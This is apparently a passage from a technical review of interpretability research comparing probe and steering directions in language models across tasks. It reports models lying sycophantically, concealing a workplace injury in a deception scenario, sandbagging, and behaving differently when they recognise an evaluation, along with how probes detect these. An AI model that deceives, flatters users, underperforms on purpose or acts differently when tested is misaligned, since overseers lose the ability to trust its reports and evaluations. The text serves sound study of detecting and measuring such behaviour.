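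Projecting the activations onto the probes' directions first makes the comparison more specific, but the resulting similarity score needs a baseline. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) compared probe-projected activations with random projections of the same activations, and CKA reached about 0.2.

### Weighting the cosine by the data

A plain cosine counts every dimension equally, including those in which the data barely vary. A probe's weights in such dimensions have almost no effect on its scores, but they can dominate the cosine. The covariance-weighted cosine, also called the Mahalanobis cosine, corrects for this:

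cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) · √(vᵀΣv))

Here u and v are the two probes' directions, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the target task. The result equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on that task's data.

The probes u = (1, 3) and v = (1, −3) have a plain cosine of (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they appear to be nearly opposite. But if the activations have variance 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, with no correlation between the axes, the weighted cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83. The probes give similar scores because they agree on the axis where the examples differ most. The plain cosine can also make probes look similar when their scores are nearly opposite. Changing v to (−1, 3) gives a plain cosine of 0.8 and a weighted cosine of −0.83.

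Ying and colleagues found that the weighted cosine predicted transfer between their truth datasets almost perfectly. A straight line accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the plain cosine. In a follow-up, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, explain why. Let s be the gap between the two classes' average scores, divided by the typical spread within a class. If the classes are equally common and their scores follow normal distributions, then

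AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the target task's own probe also separates the classes very well, then

cos_Σ ≈ s/√(4 + s²)

At s = 1 these formulas give an AUROC of 0.76 and a weighted cosine of 0.45. At s = 2 they give 0.92 and 0.71. Both curves flatten as s grows, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line.

The relationship held with an R² above 0.93 across three models, several layers and three subject areas, while the plain cosine's R² fell as low as 0.06. With difference-in-means vectors, the weighted cosine's R² was only 0.79. Al Zami and colleagues also found the weighted cosine better than the plain cosine on their own data, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41 in one analysis and 0.82 against 0.19 in another.

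However, the weighted cosine adds little independent evidence of a shared representation. The expression s/√(4 + s²) is also the textbook formula for the correlation between a score and a two-valued label. When the target probe is nearly perfect, the weighted cosine therefore measures how well the source probe's scores match the target labels, which is itself a measure of transfer. Al Zami and colleagues note this limitation, and in their second analysis the direct correlation with the labels fitted transfer even better, with an R² of 0.93. The weighted cosine is most useful for showing when a low plain cosine is misleading. But it needs labelled examples from the target task, so it can't predict transfer to a task without any.

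### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying and colleagues proposed the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis, that a model has truth directions at many levels of generality, to explain why some researchers found a general truth direction and others found only task-specific ones. They tested it mainly on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with true and false statements of five kinds: definitional ("a triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. They also included three earlier tests of deception and built two new datasets of lies.

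The sycophantic lies came from science and mathematics questions. Ying and colleagues asked the model each question plainly, then again with a biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer. They counted a response as a lie when the model abandoned its original answer for the user's. In the matching honest case, the same user favoured the model's original answer and the model kept it. The model agreed with the user in both cases, so agreement alone could not distinguish the lies from the honest answers.

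In the expectation-inverted dataset, the model was prompted to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement violated the user's expectation and Ying and colleagues labelled it a lie. This reversed the usual relation between truth and honesty, much as Jayabahu's rival trials did.

Probes scored above 0.95 when tested on the same domain they were trained on. A probe trained on definitions reached 0.99 on empirical facts, but probes for the five kinds of truth scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, well below chance, as expected if it partly tracked literal truth with the labels reversed.

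The joint probe, trained on all the domains together, performed about as well on each domain as the best single-domain probe. A general direction may therefore exist even when probes trained on one domain fail to transfer to others. Training on one domain can produce a probe that uses a direction specific to that domain, even if a general direction would work equally well there.

A joint linear probe can separate true from false in every training domain even if the model has no single truth variable. Suppose that feature f indicates truth only in domain A, feature g indicates it only in domain B, and each is constant in the other domain. A probe for either feature alone fails to transfer, but f + g ranks the examples perfectly in both domains. Azizian and colleagues found a similar pattern, where one probe trained on all seven of their datasets worked about as well as the sum of the seven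 separate probes.

Leaving one domain out of training is a harder test, because the probe can't include a direction learned from that domain. Azizian and colleagues trained on six datasets and found that performance dropped substantially on the seventh. Al Zami and colleagues had more success with lies. Their probes averaged 0.850 when trained on all the other datasets and 0.732 when trained on a single dataset, though the two averages cover slightly different sets of tests. More varied training seems to help for some sets of tasks, but it does not guarantee transfer to a new task.

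Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on other kinds of deception. A standard probe transferred poorly, scoring 0.706 on reports that concealed insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Yoo and Skapars then split the role-play activations into principal components, the perpendicular directions along which they vary most. Probes that used only 8 to 15 of the first 100 components, with weights fitted only to role-play, scored 0.929 on insider trading and 0.832 on sandbagging, close to probes trained on those tasks.

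This suggests the standard probe failed because it mixed general features with features specific to role-play. But Yoo and Skapars chose the components using labels from the target task. By chance, about half of the 100 components would have weights of the right sign for the target, so a search could assemble a successful probe from incidental features. When a language model instead chose components from descriptions of what they responded to, without target data, the scores were 0.881 on insider trading and 0.662 on sandbagging. The evidence for a shared component is therefore much stronger for insider trading.

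### Separating general and specific directions by erasure

To check whether the five kinds of truth have one shared representation and no others, as the strong transfer among them might suggest, Ying and colleagues removed the general directions and looked for what remained. They trained a probe on all domains, projected its direction out of the activations, and trained another on the result. Repeating this gave a series of perpendicular general directions. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading.

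They then found directions shared by smaller groups of domains, removed those too, and trained on each domain separately. The remaining directions were accurate in their own domain but close to chance in most others. Successful transfer therefore does not rule out domain-specific directions.

Ying and colleagues looked for intermediate directions with a second procedure, LEACE, which changes the activations as little as possible while removing all the information a linear probe could use to predict a label. They erased truth information for one domain of statements, such as definitions, then trained new probes on every domain. Probes for the erased domain performed at chance, but the other probes remained accurate in their own domains. Those probes still transferred to some domains and failed completely on others, so erasure had removed directions that certain domains shared. A mathematical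 model fitted to these results assigned the most weight to subspaces shared by three to six domains.

These experiments make it hard to defend either a single truth direction or complete separation in the activations, but they don't show that the model uses each direction to assess truth. A specific direction might instead track a regularity in how one kind of false statement is written, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their model-generated statements may contain such regularities.

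The arrangement also differs before and after post-training. Ying and colleagues trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth and tested them on sycophantic lies. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. They found a similar change in the Qwen models only when they restricted the probes' weights more strongly. They suggest that the greater separation between sycophantic lies and the other types of truth may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The comparison doesn't test that explanation, because post-training changes many things at once and could produce the separation and the sycophancy independently.

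### Steering with general and specific truth directions

Ying and colleagues then tested whether the directions affected Llama-8B's answers to 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one.

Steering with domain-specific directions increased this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction reduced it by 0.07. These effects are small, equivalent to raising the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5% or lowering them by about 7%. The domain-specific directions that worked mainly made wrong answers less probable, while the general direction made both answers more probable but raised the wrong one more.

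Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be only a sum of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence the output. If so, the general direction could be useful for detecting falsehoods across domains but poor for changing behaviour. The steering test can't establish this, because all the questions were factual, which favoured directions learned from factual statements. The general direction also included variation related to sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophantic lies lowered performance even more than the general one did. A fairer comparison would also apply every direction to sycophantic, ethical and logical tasks. If the general direction consistently failed where each task's own direction worked, the case that it is only a sum would be much stronger.

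### Instructed and spontaneous deception

Most deception datasets instruct the model to deceive, but developers worry more about models that deceive without being told to. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) compared the two kinds of deception in Llama-3.1-70B. In one spontaneous scenario, the model compiles safety logs for a factory and has information that a failed machine guard injured a worker. According to the prompt, reporting the failure will bring a stop-work order and fines. A user then asks whether the guard failed. Luikham distinguished fabrication (stating something false) from omission (withholding relevant facts).

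Averaged over the words of the response, the directions for spontaneous and instructed deception had a cosine similarity of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission. Probes transferred better from spontaneous to instructed deception than the reverse. A probe trained on spontaneous deception was 98.0% accurate on instructed deception, compared with 100% for a probe trained on instructed deception. The best probe trained on instructed deception was 89.3% accurate on spontaneous deception, compared with 93.4% for one trained on spontaneous deception. When the probes also had to identify the kind of deception, those trained on instructed examples correctly labelled only 16.4% of spontaneous fabrications. So although spontaneous and instructed deception shared a signal, this didn't mean that the model represented the types of deception the same way in both.

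Luikham also steered the model in each setting with directions from the other setting. The table gives deception scores from a judge model, on a scale of 0 to 100, for steering towards deception. The transfer ratios compare how much steering raised the scores.

| Prompts | Deception | Before steering | Own direction | Other setting's direction | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | Fabrication | 6.2 | 45.9 | 84.8 | 2.0 |
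| Spontaneous | Omission | 49.7 | 87.8 | 75.5 | 0.7 |
| Instructed to be honest | Fabrication | 0.0 | 78.3 | 22.4 | 0.3 |
| Instructed to be honest | Omission | 1.1 | 82.1 | 80.9 | 1.0 |

Luikham concludes that instructed directions generally steer better, the reverse of the pattern for probes. The difference is large for fabrication, but for omission the spontaneous direction was stronger on spontaneous prompts and the two were about equally strong on the others. Random directions left the fabrication score on spontaneous prompts between 3.9 and 7.3, so general disruption does not explain the increase there. A high ratio, such as 2, can't establish a shared variable on its own, because the instructed direction may simply push the model harder towards false statements.

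Probes worked best on the response, but the most effective steering directions, including those in the table, came from the last token of the prompt. At that token, a probe could barely detect spontaneous deception, and the cosines between the two settings' directions were only 0.052 for fabrication and 0.008 for omission. Luikham measured these cosines at layer 35 but steered at layers 19 to 32, so the cosines don't describe the vectors used for steering. Measuring the cosines at the steered layers would show whether nearly perpendicular directions had such similar effects, which is what a shared output route would produce.

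## Steering one task with a direction taken from another

Luikham's experiment used two settings and steered each of them with vectors from both. The same design works for any number of tasks.

### Filling in a transfer matrix

The experimenter computes a difference-in-means vector for each task and scales the vectors to the same length. They then add each vector to the activations while the model works on new examples from every task, including the one the vector came from, and repeat this over a range of positive and negative strengths. Five tasks give 25 combinations of vector and task. If E_ij is the effect of task i's vector on the behaviour in task j, the transfer ratio is

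T_ij = E_ij / E_jj

The ratios form a matrix with 1s on the diagonal. A good measure of the effect is the slope of the behaviour's rate against the steering strength. Some researchers instead report the gap between the highest and lowest rates, which has no sign and is above zero even when the rate only fluctuates at random. The ratio is unreliable when a task's own vector has little effect, because the denominator is then close to zero.

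Strong steering makes a model write nonsense, so every combination needs a coherence check. Baez and colleagues used only strengths at which at least 90% of replies were either clearly sycophantic or clearly not. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, had a judge model score coherence from 0 to 100 and looked for settings that averaged at least 75. The experimenter should also test several random vectors of the same length over the same range of strengths, because any single one may happen to affect the behaviour.

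The choice of layer can bias the matrix too. Baez and colleagues steered each model at the layer where vectors had the largest effect on their own tasks. This favours the diagonal, so the transfer ratios may be lower than at a neutrally chosen layer.

Vectors of equal length can still differ in how strongly they act on the model. Suppose two tasks share a single variable, task i's vector raises that variable by p_i, and the behaviour in task j rises by q_j for each unit of it. Then E_ij = p_i q_j and T_ij = p_i / p_j, so

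T_ij × T_ji = 1

A ratio of 2 in one direction should therefore come with a ratio of 0.5 in the other, for a product of 1. Luikham's ratios for fabrication were 2.0 and 0.3, with a product of about 0.6, so a difference in strength explains only some of the asymmetry. In the worked example from the first section, the product is 1 for a shared variable, 0.25 for the shared core, 0.07 for correlated features and 0 for separate mechanisms. It is also 1 for a shared output route, so it can't distinguish that from a shared variable.

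### Double dissociation

When both ratios are near zero, each vector changes its own behaviour but not the other, which is a double dissociation. Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the idea in 1955 in the study of brain injury. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) illustrates it with two patients. After surgeons removed parts of both temporal lobes, patient HM could still repeat six digits but could not form new long-term memories. Patient KF, who had a severe head injury, could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. KF's case was evidence against the view, which most psychologists then held, that information reaches long-term memory through short-term memory.

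A single patient who does better on one task than another doesn't show that the tasks use separate systems, because one task may simply be harder. For example, damage to a single system could leave a patient able to read common words but not rare ones. In *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* (1988), Tim Shallice showed that even two patients with opposite patterns can mislead. Mild damage to a single system could leave one patient with scores of 95 on task I and 70 on task II, while severe damage to the same system could leave another with 20 and 45. Each patient does better on a different task, but they differ only in the amount of damage. Ruling out this explanation requires each patient to outperform the other on one of the tasks.

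The equivalent condition for steering is that each task responds more to its own vector than to the other task's vector, so both transfer ratios are below 1. A single shared variable can't produce this, because the two ratios would then have to multiply to 1.

Davies argues that a double dissociation is evidence for separate systems but never proof, because other explanations remain possible. For example, both tasks may use the same two components, with each task depending more on a different one. Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, demonstrated something similar in an artificial neural network that pronounced words by way of their meanings.

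In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria (2005) explains Plaut's result. The network had learned 40 words. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words, so reading them depended more on a group of "clean-up" units that refined the network's representation of meaning. Removing connections to those units mostly harmed the reading of concrete words, while removing connections between the letters and the next layer mostly harmed the reading of abstract words. The network used both sets of connections for both kinds of word.

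Bullinaria thinks the disagreement is mainly about whether to call the two damaged sites "modules", since they did contribute differently to the two kinds of word. Bullinaria also warns that in small networks a single unit can matter so much that it acts as a module. Some apparent double dissociations in small networks became single dissociations once the networks had more units.

Chance can also produce a double dissociation. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, describe a network with a single mechanism whose apparent double dissociations were the two tails of a bell curve. Similarly, if an experimenter tries steering at dozens of layers and strengths, then reports the most selective results, that selectivity may be due to chance.

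### Genuine agreement, sycophantic agreement and praise

Vennemeyer and colleagues looked for double dissociations among three behaviours. In their arithmetic and factual questions, the user suggests an answer, which is right in half of the cases. The model's response then falls into one of four categories:

| | Model's answer is correct | Model's answer is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Model agrees with the user | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement |
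| Model disagrees with the user | Correct disagreement | Incorrect disagreement |

They kept a question only if, without a suggestion, the model gave the correct answer in at least 80% of 50 sampled replies and that answer was at least about 2.7 times as probable as the next most probable one. They added praise for the user to some responses so that praise varied independently of agreement.

The direction for each behaviour combines vectors from nine datasets. Each vector is the average activation for that behaviour minus the average for all other examples. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in the early layers. This fell to about 0.07 by layer 25 and partly recovered from layer 30 onwards. The praise direction stayed nearly perpendicular to both, with cosine similarities below 0.2 in every layer. Four other models had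 the same general pattern.

Steering was also selective. Averaged over layers in Qwen3-30B, the sycophantic-agreement vector changed sycophantic agreement by 16.6 percentage points, and genuine agreement and praise by at most 1.0 each. The genuine-agreement vector changed genuine agreement by 8.7 points and the praise vector changed praise by 9.3, and neither vector changed any other behaviour by more than 0.4. Steering remained selective after Vennemeyer and colleagues projected out the directions for the other two behaviours.

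The model's behavior before steering makes the agreement results look more independent than they are. It almost never agreed with a user who was wrong and always agreed with one who was right. Vennemeyer and colleagues steered sycophantic agreement only upwards and genuine agreement only downwards. A vector that just made the model more agreeable would also have raised sycophantic agreement while leaving genuine agreement at its maximum. Subtracting the same vector would have lowered genuine agreement while sycophantic agreement stayed near zero.

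Another experiment, with questions from TruthfulQA, partly avoids this problem because Qwen3-30B's answers agreed with users' misinformation 49.8% of the time before steering. The sycophantic-agreement vector changed the rate of sycophantic agreement by 7.4 percentage points between the strongest negative and strongest positive steering. The genuine-agreement vector changed it by 1.1 points, a transfer ratio of 0.15. Genuine agreement changed by 3.8 points with its own vector and by 0.3 with the sycophantic-agreement vector, a ratio of 0.08. Both ratios are far below 1, which is hard to explain if one variable controls both kinds of agreement. But the effects are small, and 0.3 points is about 7 of the 2,451 answers.

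### How two shared variables could produce the same result

Even a real double dissociation between the two kinds of agreement would not show that the model has a variable specifically for sycophantic agreement. The model could have one variable for agreeing with the user and another for giving a correct answer, and use both in every case.

Let a and c be perpendicular directions of equal length for agreement and correctness, and suppose that the four categories in the grid are equally common. The average activation is then a for sycophantic agreement, a + c for genuine agreement, c for correct disagreement and 0 for incorrect disagreement. Subtracting the average of the other three categories gives

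v_sycophantic = a − (a + 2c)/3 = ⅔(a − c)

v_genuine = (a + c) − (a + c)/3 = ⅔(a + c)

The cosine between these vectors is exactly 0. In early layers, where the model may not yet have computed whether the answer is correct, c is missing and the cosine is 1. So these two variables would produce roughly the fall from 0.99 to 0.07.

They would also make steering selective. Adding v_sycophantic pushes the model towards agreement and towards incorrect answers. Both changes favour the user's answer when the user is wrong, but they cancel out when the user is right. Subtracting v_genuine pushes the model away from agreement and away from correct answers. Both changes count against the user's answer when the user is right, but they cancel out when the user is wrong. Projecting out one vector would not change the other, because they are perpendicular. Davies describes a similar arrangement, in which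 two tasks rely on the same two components in different ways.

One could test this account with an agreement vector taken from conversations about opinions, where no answer is correct, and a truth vector taken from statements with no user present. If the agreement vector minus the truth vector steers sycophantic agreement as well as v_sycophantic does, a dedicated variable is unnecessary. If it doesn't, the case for a dedicated variable is stronger, although the model could also represent agreement with opinions and agreement with facts separately.

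### Praise and other measures of sycophancy

This problem does not affect the evidence that praise is separate from agreement, because praise varied independently of whether the answer was correct. That evidence is weaker in Llama-3.1-8B than in Qwen3-30B, though. In Llama, the praise vector changed praise by 38.8 points on average and the more affected kind of agreement by 7.9. Vennemeyer and colleagues count this as selective because the effect on praise is several times the effect on agreement. But the vectors for sycophantic and genuine agreement changed their own behaviours by only 7.1 and 7.6 points. The praise vector therefore affected agreement about as much as agreement's own vectors did, which is the comparison a transfer ratio measures. This may be because the praise vector was a stronger intervention overall. Comparing vectors of equal length over a range of strengths would help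 to check this.

Ratios can also depend on how the experimenter measures the behaviour. Vennemeyer and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B on SYCON-Bench, a set of longer conversations in which the user keeps pressing a false belief. The sycophantic-agreement vector made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 turns for the genuine-agreement vector. That ratio of 0.08 suggests almost complete separation. The same vectors increased the number of times the model changed its position by 0.14 and 0.10 respectively, a ratio of 0.71, which suggests a good deal of overlap.

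A vector computed from a mixture of behaviours contains part of each one's direction, so it can change all of them even if they have separate representations. These results are therefore consistent with earlier work in which researchers steered "sycophancy" as a whole with a single vector.

Vennemeyer and colleagues mainly compared different behaviours, but they also have some evidence about whether the same behaviour has a common representation across tasks. In Llama-3.3-70B, vectors from arithmetic and from general factual claims had a cosine of 0.68 at the final token of the response. Two tokens earlier it was −0.12, so a comparison between tasks can depend heavily on token position.

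### Factual and opinion sycophancy in two models

Baez and colleagues compared sycophancy about facts with sycophancy about opinions. In each conversation, the user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, and the assistant corrects the claim or takes a more neutral position. The user then objects with a stock phrase such as "That's plain wrong." For each kind of conversation, Baez and colleagues used 500 replies in which the model gave in and 500 in which it did not, and balanced the average lengths of the two groups.

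The vectors for the two kinds of sycophancy were similar in Gemma-3-12B, with a cosine of 0.84, but not in Llama-3.1-8B, where the cosine was −0.11. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the lowest and highest rates of sycophancy that steering produced.

| Model | Sycophancy measured | Own vector | Other kind's vector | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Factual | 68 | 64 | 0.94 |
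| Gemma | Opinion | 80 | 82 | 1.03 |
| Llama | Factual | 22 | 11 | 0.50 |
| Llama | Opinion | 59 | 19 | 0.32 |

Baez and colleagues label each range by the kind of sycophancy they measured. The 11 points are therefore the effect of the opinion vector on factual sycophancy and should be compared with 22. Reading the labels as the source of the vector would instead give ratios of 19/22 (0.86) for the opinion vector and 11/59 (0.19) for the factual vector.

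The product of the two ratios is 0.96 for Gemma, close to the 1 expected if the two kinds of sycophancy share a variable, and 0.16 for Llama. When applied to the other kind of sycophancy, each Llama vector still had between a third and a half of the effect of that kind's own vector, so the result is not a clean double dissociation. A late stage that both kinds use could explain why each vector affects the other kind even though the vectors are nearly perpendicular.

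Chance could also explain part of the 11-point gap between the highest and lowest rates. When Baez and colleagues steered Llama with the opinion vector, a straight line accounted for only 52% of the variation in factual sycophancy, compared with more than 90% in every other case. Random fluctuation widens the gap between the highest and lowest rates, but they didn't steer with random vectors to measure by how much.

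Another possible explanation for Gemma's high transfer is that the vectors may share a direction for producing an apology, even if Gemma has different reasons for giving in about facts and about opinions. Gemma often gives in with similar phrases in both kinds of conversation, such as "You're right to push back." A classifier given only the words of Gemma's replies detected sycophancy with an AUROC of 0.97 for facts and 0.91 for opinions, almost as well as probes on the activations (0.98 and 0.93). Testing the vectors on conversations where the model can give in without apologising, for example by choosing between two answers, would help distinguish between these explanations.

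The difference between the models matters somewhat in practice. At best, a single vector computed from both kinds of sycophancy reduced Llama's rate to 11% for facts and 14% for opinions. Applying the two separate vectors, each at its own strength, reduced the rates to 9% and 7%. Some improvement was likely because the second method has two strengths to adjust instead of one, but the gain on opinions is large enough to suggest that the single direction missed part of the behaviour. Baez and colleagues tested only one model from each family, so their results do not show whether size, training or something else caused the difference between the models.

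### Writing styles that change strength between tasks

A vector can also lose its effect in a new task for reasons that have little to do with separate representations. Subbiah and colleagues extracted vectors for 36 features of writing style, including rhyme, emojis and a formal tone, from answers to short general questions. They tuned each vector's layer and strength on the same type of question, then used the vectors to steer Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in writing emails and summaries.

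Some styles weakened in the new task and others strengthened. In both models, second-person narration and the use of headers transferred poorly, while the style of a tweet became much stronger. More styles weakened in summaries than in emails, and Subbiah and colleagues suggest that a personal style is less natural in a summary.

These changes are not transfer ratios, because Subbiah and colleagues did not extract any vectors from emails or summaries. Second-person narration, which they tested in emails, may be hard to produce there even with a vector taken from emails. If a task's own vector also has a weak effect, the transfer ratio could still be close to 1. Some of the apparent change may also come from the scoring, because one judge model scored style from 0 to 100 on the short questions and another scored it from −2 to 2 on the emails and summaries. A steering strength that works well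 for a short answer may be wrong for an email, so the procedure needs a range of strengths in every task.

### One direction applied to three tests

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) used the same direction to steer Llama-3.1-8B on three tests. The direction was the difference between the model's average activations in evaluation contexts and in ordinary-use contexts, and they added it at layers 4, 9 and 15 at once. General ability fell only a little, with accuracy on school mathematics problems dropping from 84.8% to 81.8%.

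In one test, the model read conversations and judged whether they came from an evaluation. Steering towards evaluation lowered its AUROC from 0.676 to 0.552. It also raised the share of "evaluation" answers from 78.7% to 85.2% for real evaluations and from 67.1% to 82.8% for ordinary conversations. The direction seems to have pushed the model towards one answer, which narrowed the gap between the two kinds of conversation, so the lower AUROC may not mean that the model lost the ability to recognise tests.

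The same steering raised the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points. But when Nayan and colleagues told models in the prompt that a grader would assess their responses, average compliance with harmful requests fell by 4.8 points across 35 models. The direction therefore may not represent a belief that someone is testing the model. It could partly represent the format of benchmark questions, a problem Devbunova found in probes for evaluation awareness.

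In the third test, the model had to judge whether it was under its developer's oversight. With steering, its score for distinguishing evaluation from deployment rose from −0.05 to 0.945. Nayan and colleagues also write that the steered model labelled every deployment prompt as an evaluation, which is hard to reconcile with the model getting better at telling the two apart. The direction had a large effect on the answers, but it is unclear whether it improved the model's judgement.

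Nayan and colleagues report that random vectors reproduced none of these effects. This is true for positive steering, but not for the conversation test when they steered away from evaluation. In that test, the learned direction narrowed the gap between the "evaluation" rates for the two kinds of conversation by 6.0 points, and a random vector narrowed it by 5.3. However, the learned direction lowered both rates while the random vector raised both, a difference that neither the gap nor the AUROC shows.

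The claim that evaluation awareness is not one capability rests mainly on a comparison across models. Among six measures, only 1 of 15 correlations was statistically significant. Comparisons across models are weak evidence about the internals of any one model. The steering experiment examines a single model, but its vectors come from only one source. Extracting a vector from each of the three tests and applying every vector to every test would show whether the tests respond to a common variable or whether the current direction happens to contain several.

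## When different causes push the same behaviour

A direction taken from one task can change behaviour in another even if the two tasks share no representation of the disposition. Separate causes may feed a shared output route, as in Case 3 of the worked example. Strong steering may also put the model into a generic state in which it does almost nothing, so that it stops asking questions, for example. Or the vector may represent a condition that often accompanies the disposition, such as the failed attempts that precede cheating, and that condition may affect both tasks.

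Shared routes occur in real models. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) compared refusal vectors from three extraction methods. They found that the vectors acted through largely interchangeable sets of internal connections, although the cosine similarities between them were only 0.10–0.42.

### Five trait vectors and one choice

Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, studied five traits of AI agents in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration (roughly, willingness to take risks) and deference. For each trait, Yap wrote pairs of prompts, with one prompt meant to bring out a high level of the trait and the other a low level. Yap then trained a probe on the features of a sparse autoencoder and converted the probe's weights into a steering vector. In each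 of 50 scenarios, the model could search the web, run code, read or write files, or ask the user for help. Yap ran every scenario under one unsteered and 35 steered conditions, for a total of 1,800 runs.

Without steering, 78% of the model's tool calls were questions to the user. Adding the autonomy vector at twice its original length cut these questions from 1.04 to 0.12 per run and raised other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. The other four vectors also made questions less common. The table gives effects as Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread), with every vector at twice its original length.

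| Vector | Runs without a question to the user | Other tool calls | Turns taken | Share of calls that run code or write files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Tool use | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | 0.25 | −0.52 | 0.47 |
| Risk calibration | 1.29 | 0.26 | −0.49 | 0.40 |
| Deference | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.65 |

Yap concludes that all five vectors mainly shift the model along one "agency axis" between asking and acting. The autonomy vector has 1.6 times the tool-use vector's effect on tool calls (1.00/0.62), and the tool-use vector has 0.7 times the autonomy vector's effect on autonomy (0.68/0.94). The product of these transfer ratios is about 1.2, close to the 1 that a shared variable would give. But the cosine between the two vectors is only 0.07, and a shared output route would produce both a product near 1 and a cosine near 0. Yap's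 account is close to this, since it places the axis in the model's behaviour and says that several distinct changes in the activations lead to the same outcome.

The behavioural measures are too coarse to establish even a shared route. A run counts as autonomous if it contains no question to the user, so a model that does nothing gets a perfect score. The persistence and risk vectors had the largest effects on this measure, but they also shortened the runs and added few other tool calls, which looks more like suppression than agency. When scaled to five times its length, the autonomy vector stopped all tool calls in every run.

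Yap's deference score is the autonomy score reversed. Adding the deference vector lowered this score, although it should have raised it. The prompts may explain this, because they defined deference as following instructions literally and not challenging the user, neither of which requires asking questions.

None of the 35 steered conditions used a random vector, so the experiment doesn't show how much a large disturbance in an arbitrary direction would reduce asking. Some of the disturbances were very large. When scaled to three times its length, the tool-use vector was 12.8 times Yap's measure of typical activation size.

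The best evidence of trait-specific effects is what the model did instead of asking. Under the autonomy vector, 48% of its tool calls ran code, compared with none before steering. Under the tool-use vector, scaled to three times its length, 88% of tool calls were web searches. If both vectors acted only through one ask-or-act variable, they should produce the same mix of actions when they reduce asking equally. The different mixes suggest that each vector also changes something else, but Yap did not compare them at strengths that reduced asking equally.

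### Directions that predict a behaviour without controlling it

Yap's tool-use and risk vectors came from the same layer and sparse autoencoder. Their probes predicted the labels about equally well (R² of 0.792 for tool use and 0.795 for risk), but their directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.017. Only the tool-use vector redirected the model from asking to taking other actions. At the risk vector's best setting, other tool calls did not increase, and 70% of runs had no tool calls.

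Yap's inference that the risk direction accompanies the behaviour without helping to cause it may be too strong. Yap measures risk-taking as the share of calls that run code or write files. In the table, the risk vector raised this share almost as much as the tool-use vector did (0.40 and 0.45). But the share is hard to interpret when many runs contain no calls, so the experiment does not show whether the risk direction helps cause the behaviour.

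Even when a probe detects a variable that controls behaviour, its direction may be poor for steering. Suppose the model has two activations, x = b + n and y = n, where b drives the behaviour and n is unrelated noise. Only x changes on average with the behaviour, so the difference-in-means vector is (1, 0). The best probe computes x − y to cancel the noise, so its direction is (1, −1). Steering along this direction changes y as much as x, although y has nothing to do with the behaviour.

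Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. They built a series of directions

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹v

Here v is the difference-in-means vector, Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a probe that corrects for noise, and a large λ gives v itself. For a fair comparison, each direction was applied at the steering strength that changed the model's predictions on neutral text by a fixed amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best steering directions were at least as close to v as the best probing directions. A transfer matrix built from probe directions could therefore understate what two tasks share.

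The angle between the best direction for detecting a behaviour and the best direction for controlling it varies by behaviour. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), it was near 0° for answer format and about 83° for hallucination. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) suggests that one reason is that a model can represent a concept in a way that does not align with its output. Steering with a difference-in-means vector then has no effect.

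Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found a direction in Gemma 3 4B that showed whether a person's gain or loss was still open or already settled. It worked on new prompts, but steering with it did not reliably change how much the model bet. On a scale up to 1,000 francs, the average bet rose by 7 francs at a strength of +50 and by 12 at −50, and the median change was zero both times. If the direction controlled betting, reversing its sign should reverse its effect on bets. Because the average rose with both signs, the change may only be a result of disturbing the model.

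### Why behaviour does not identify a unique vector

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that many different vectors can have the same effect, so behaviour can't identify the one that the model uses. Let o(h) be the scores that the model gives to every possible next token when its activations are h. For a small steering strength α,

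o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

The matrix J, called the Jacobian, gives the change in each output score per unit change in each activation. Suppose there is a vector v₀ with Jv₀ = 0, so that adding it changes no score. Then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

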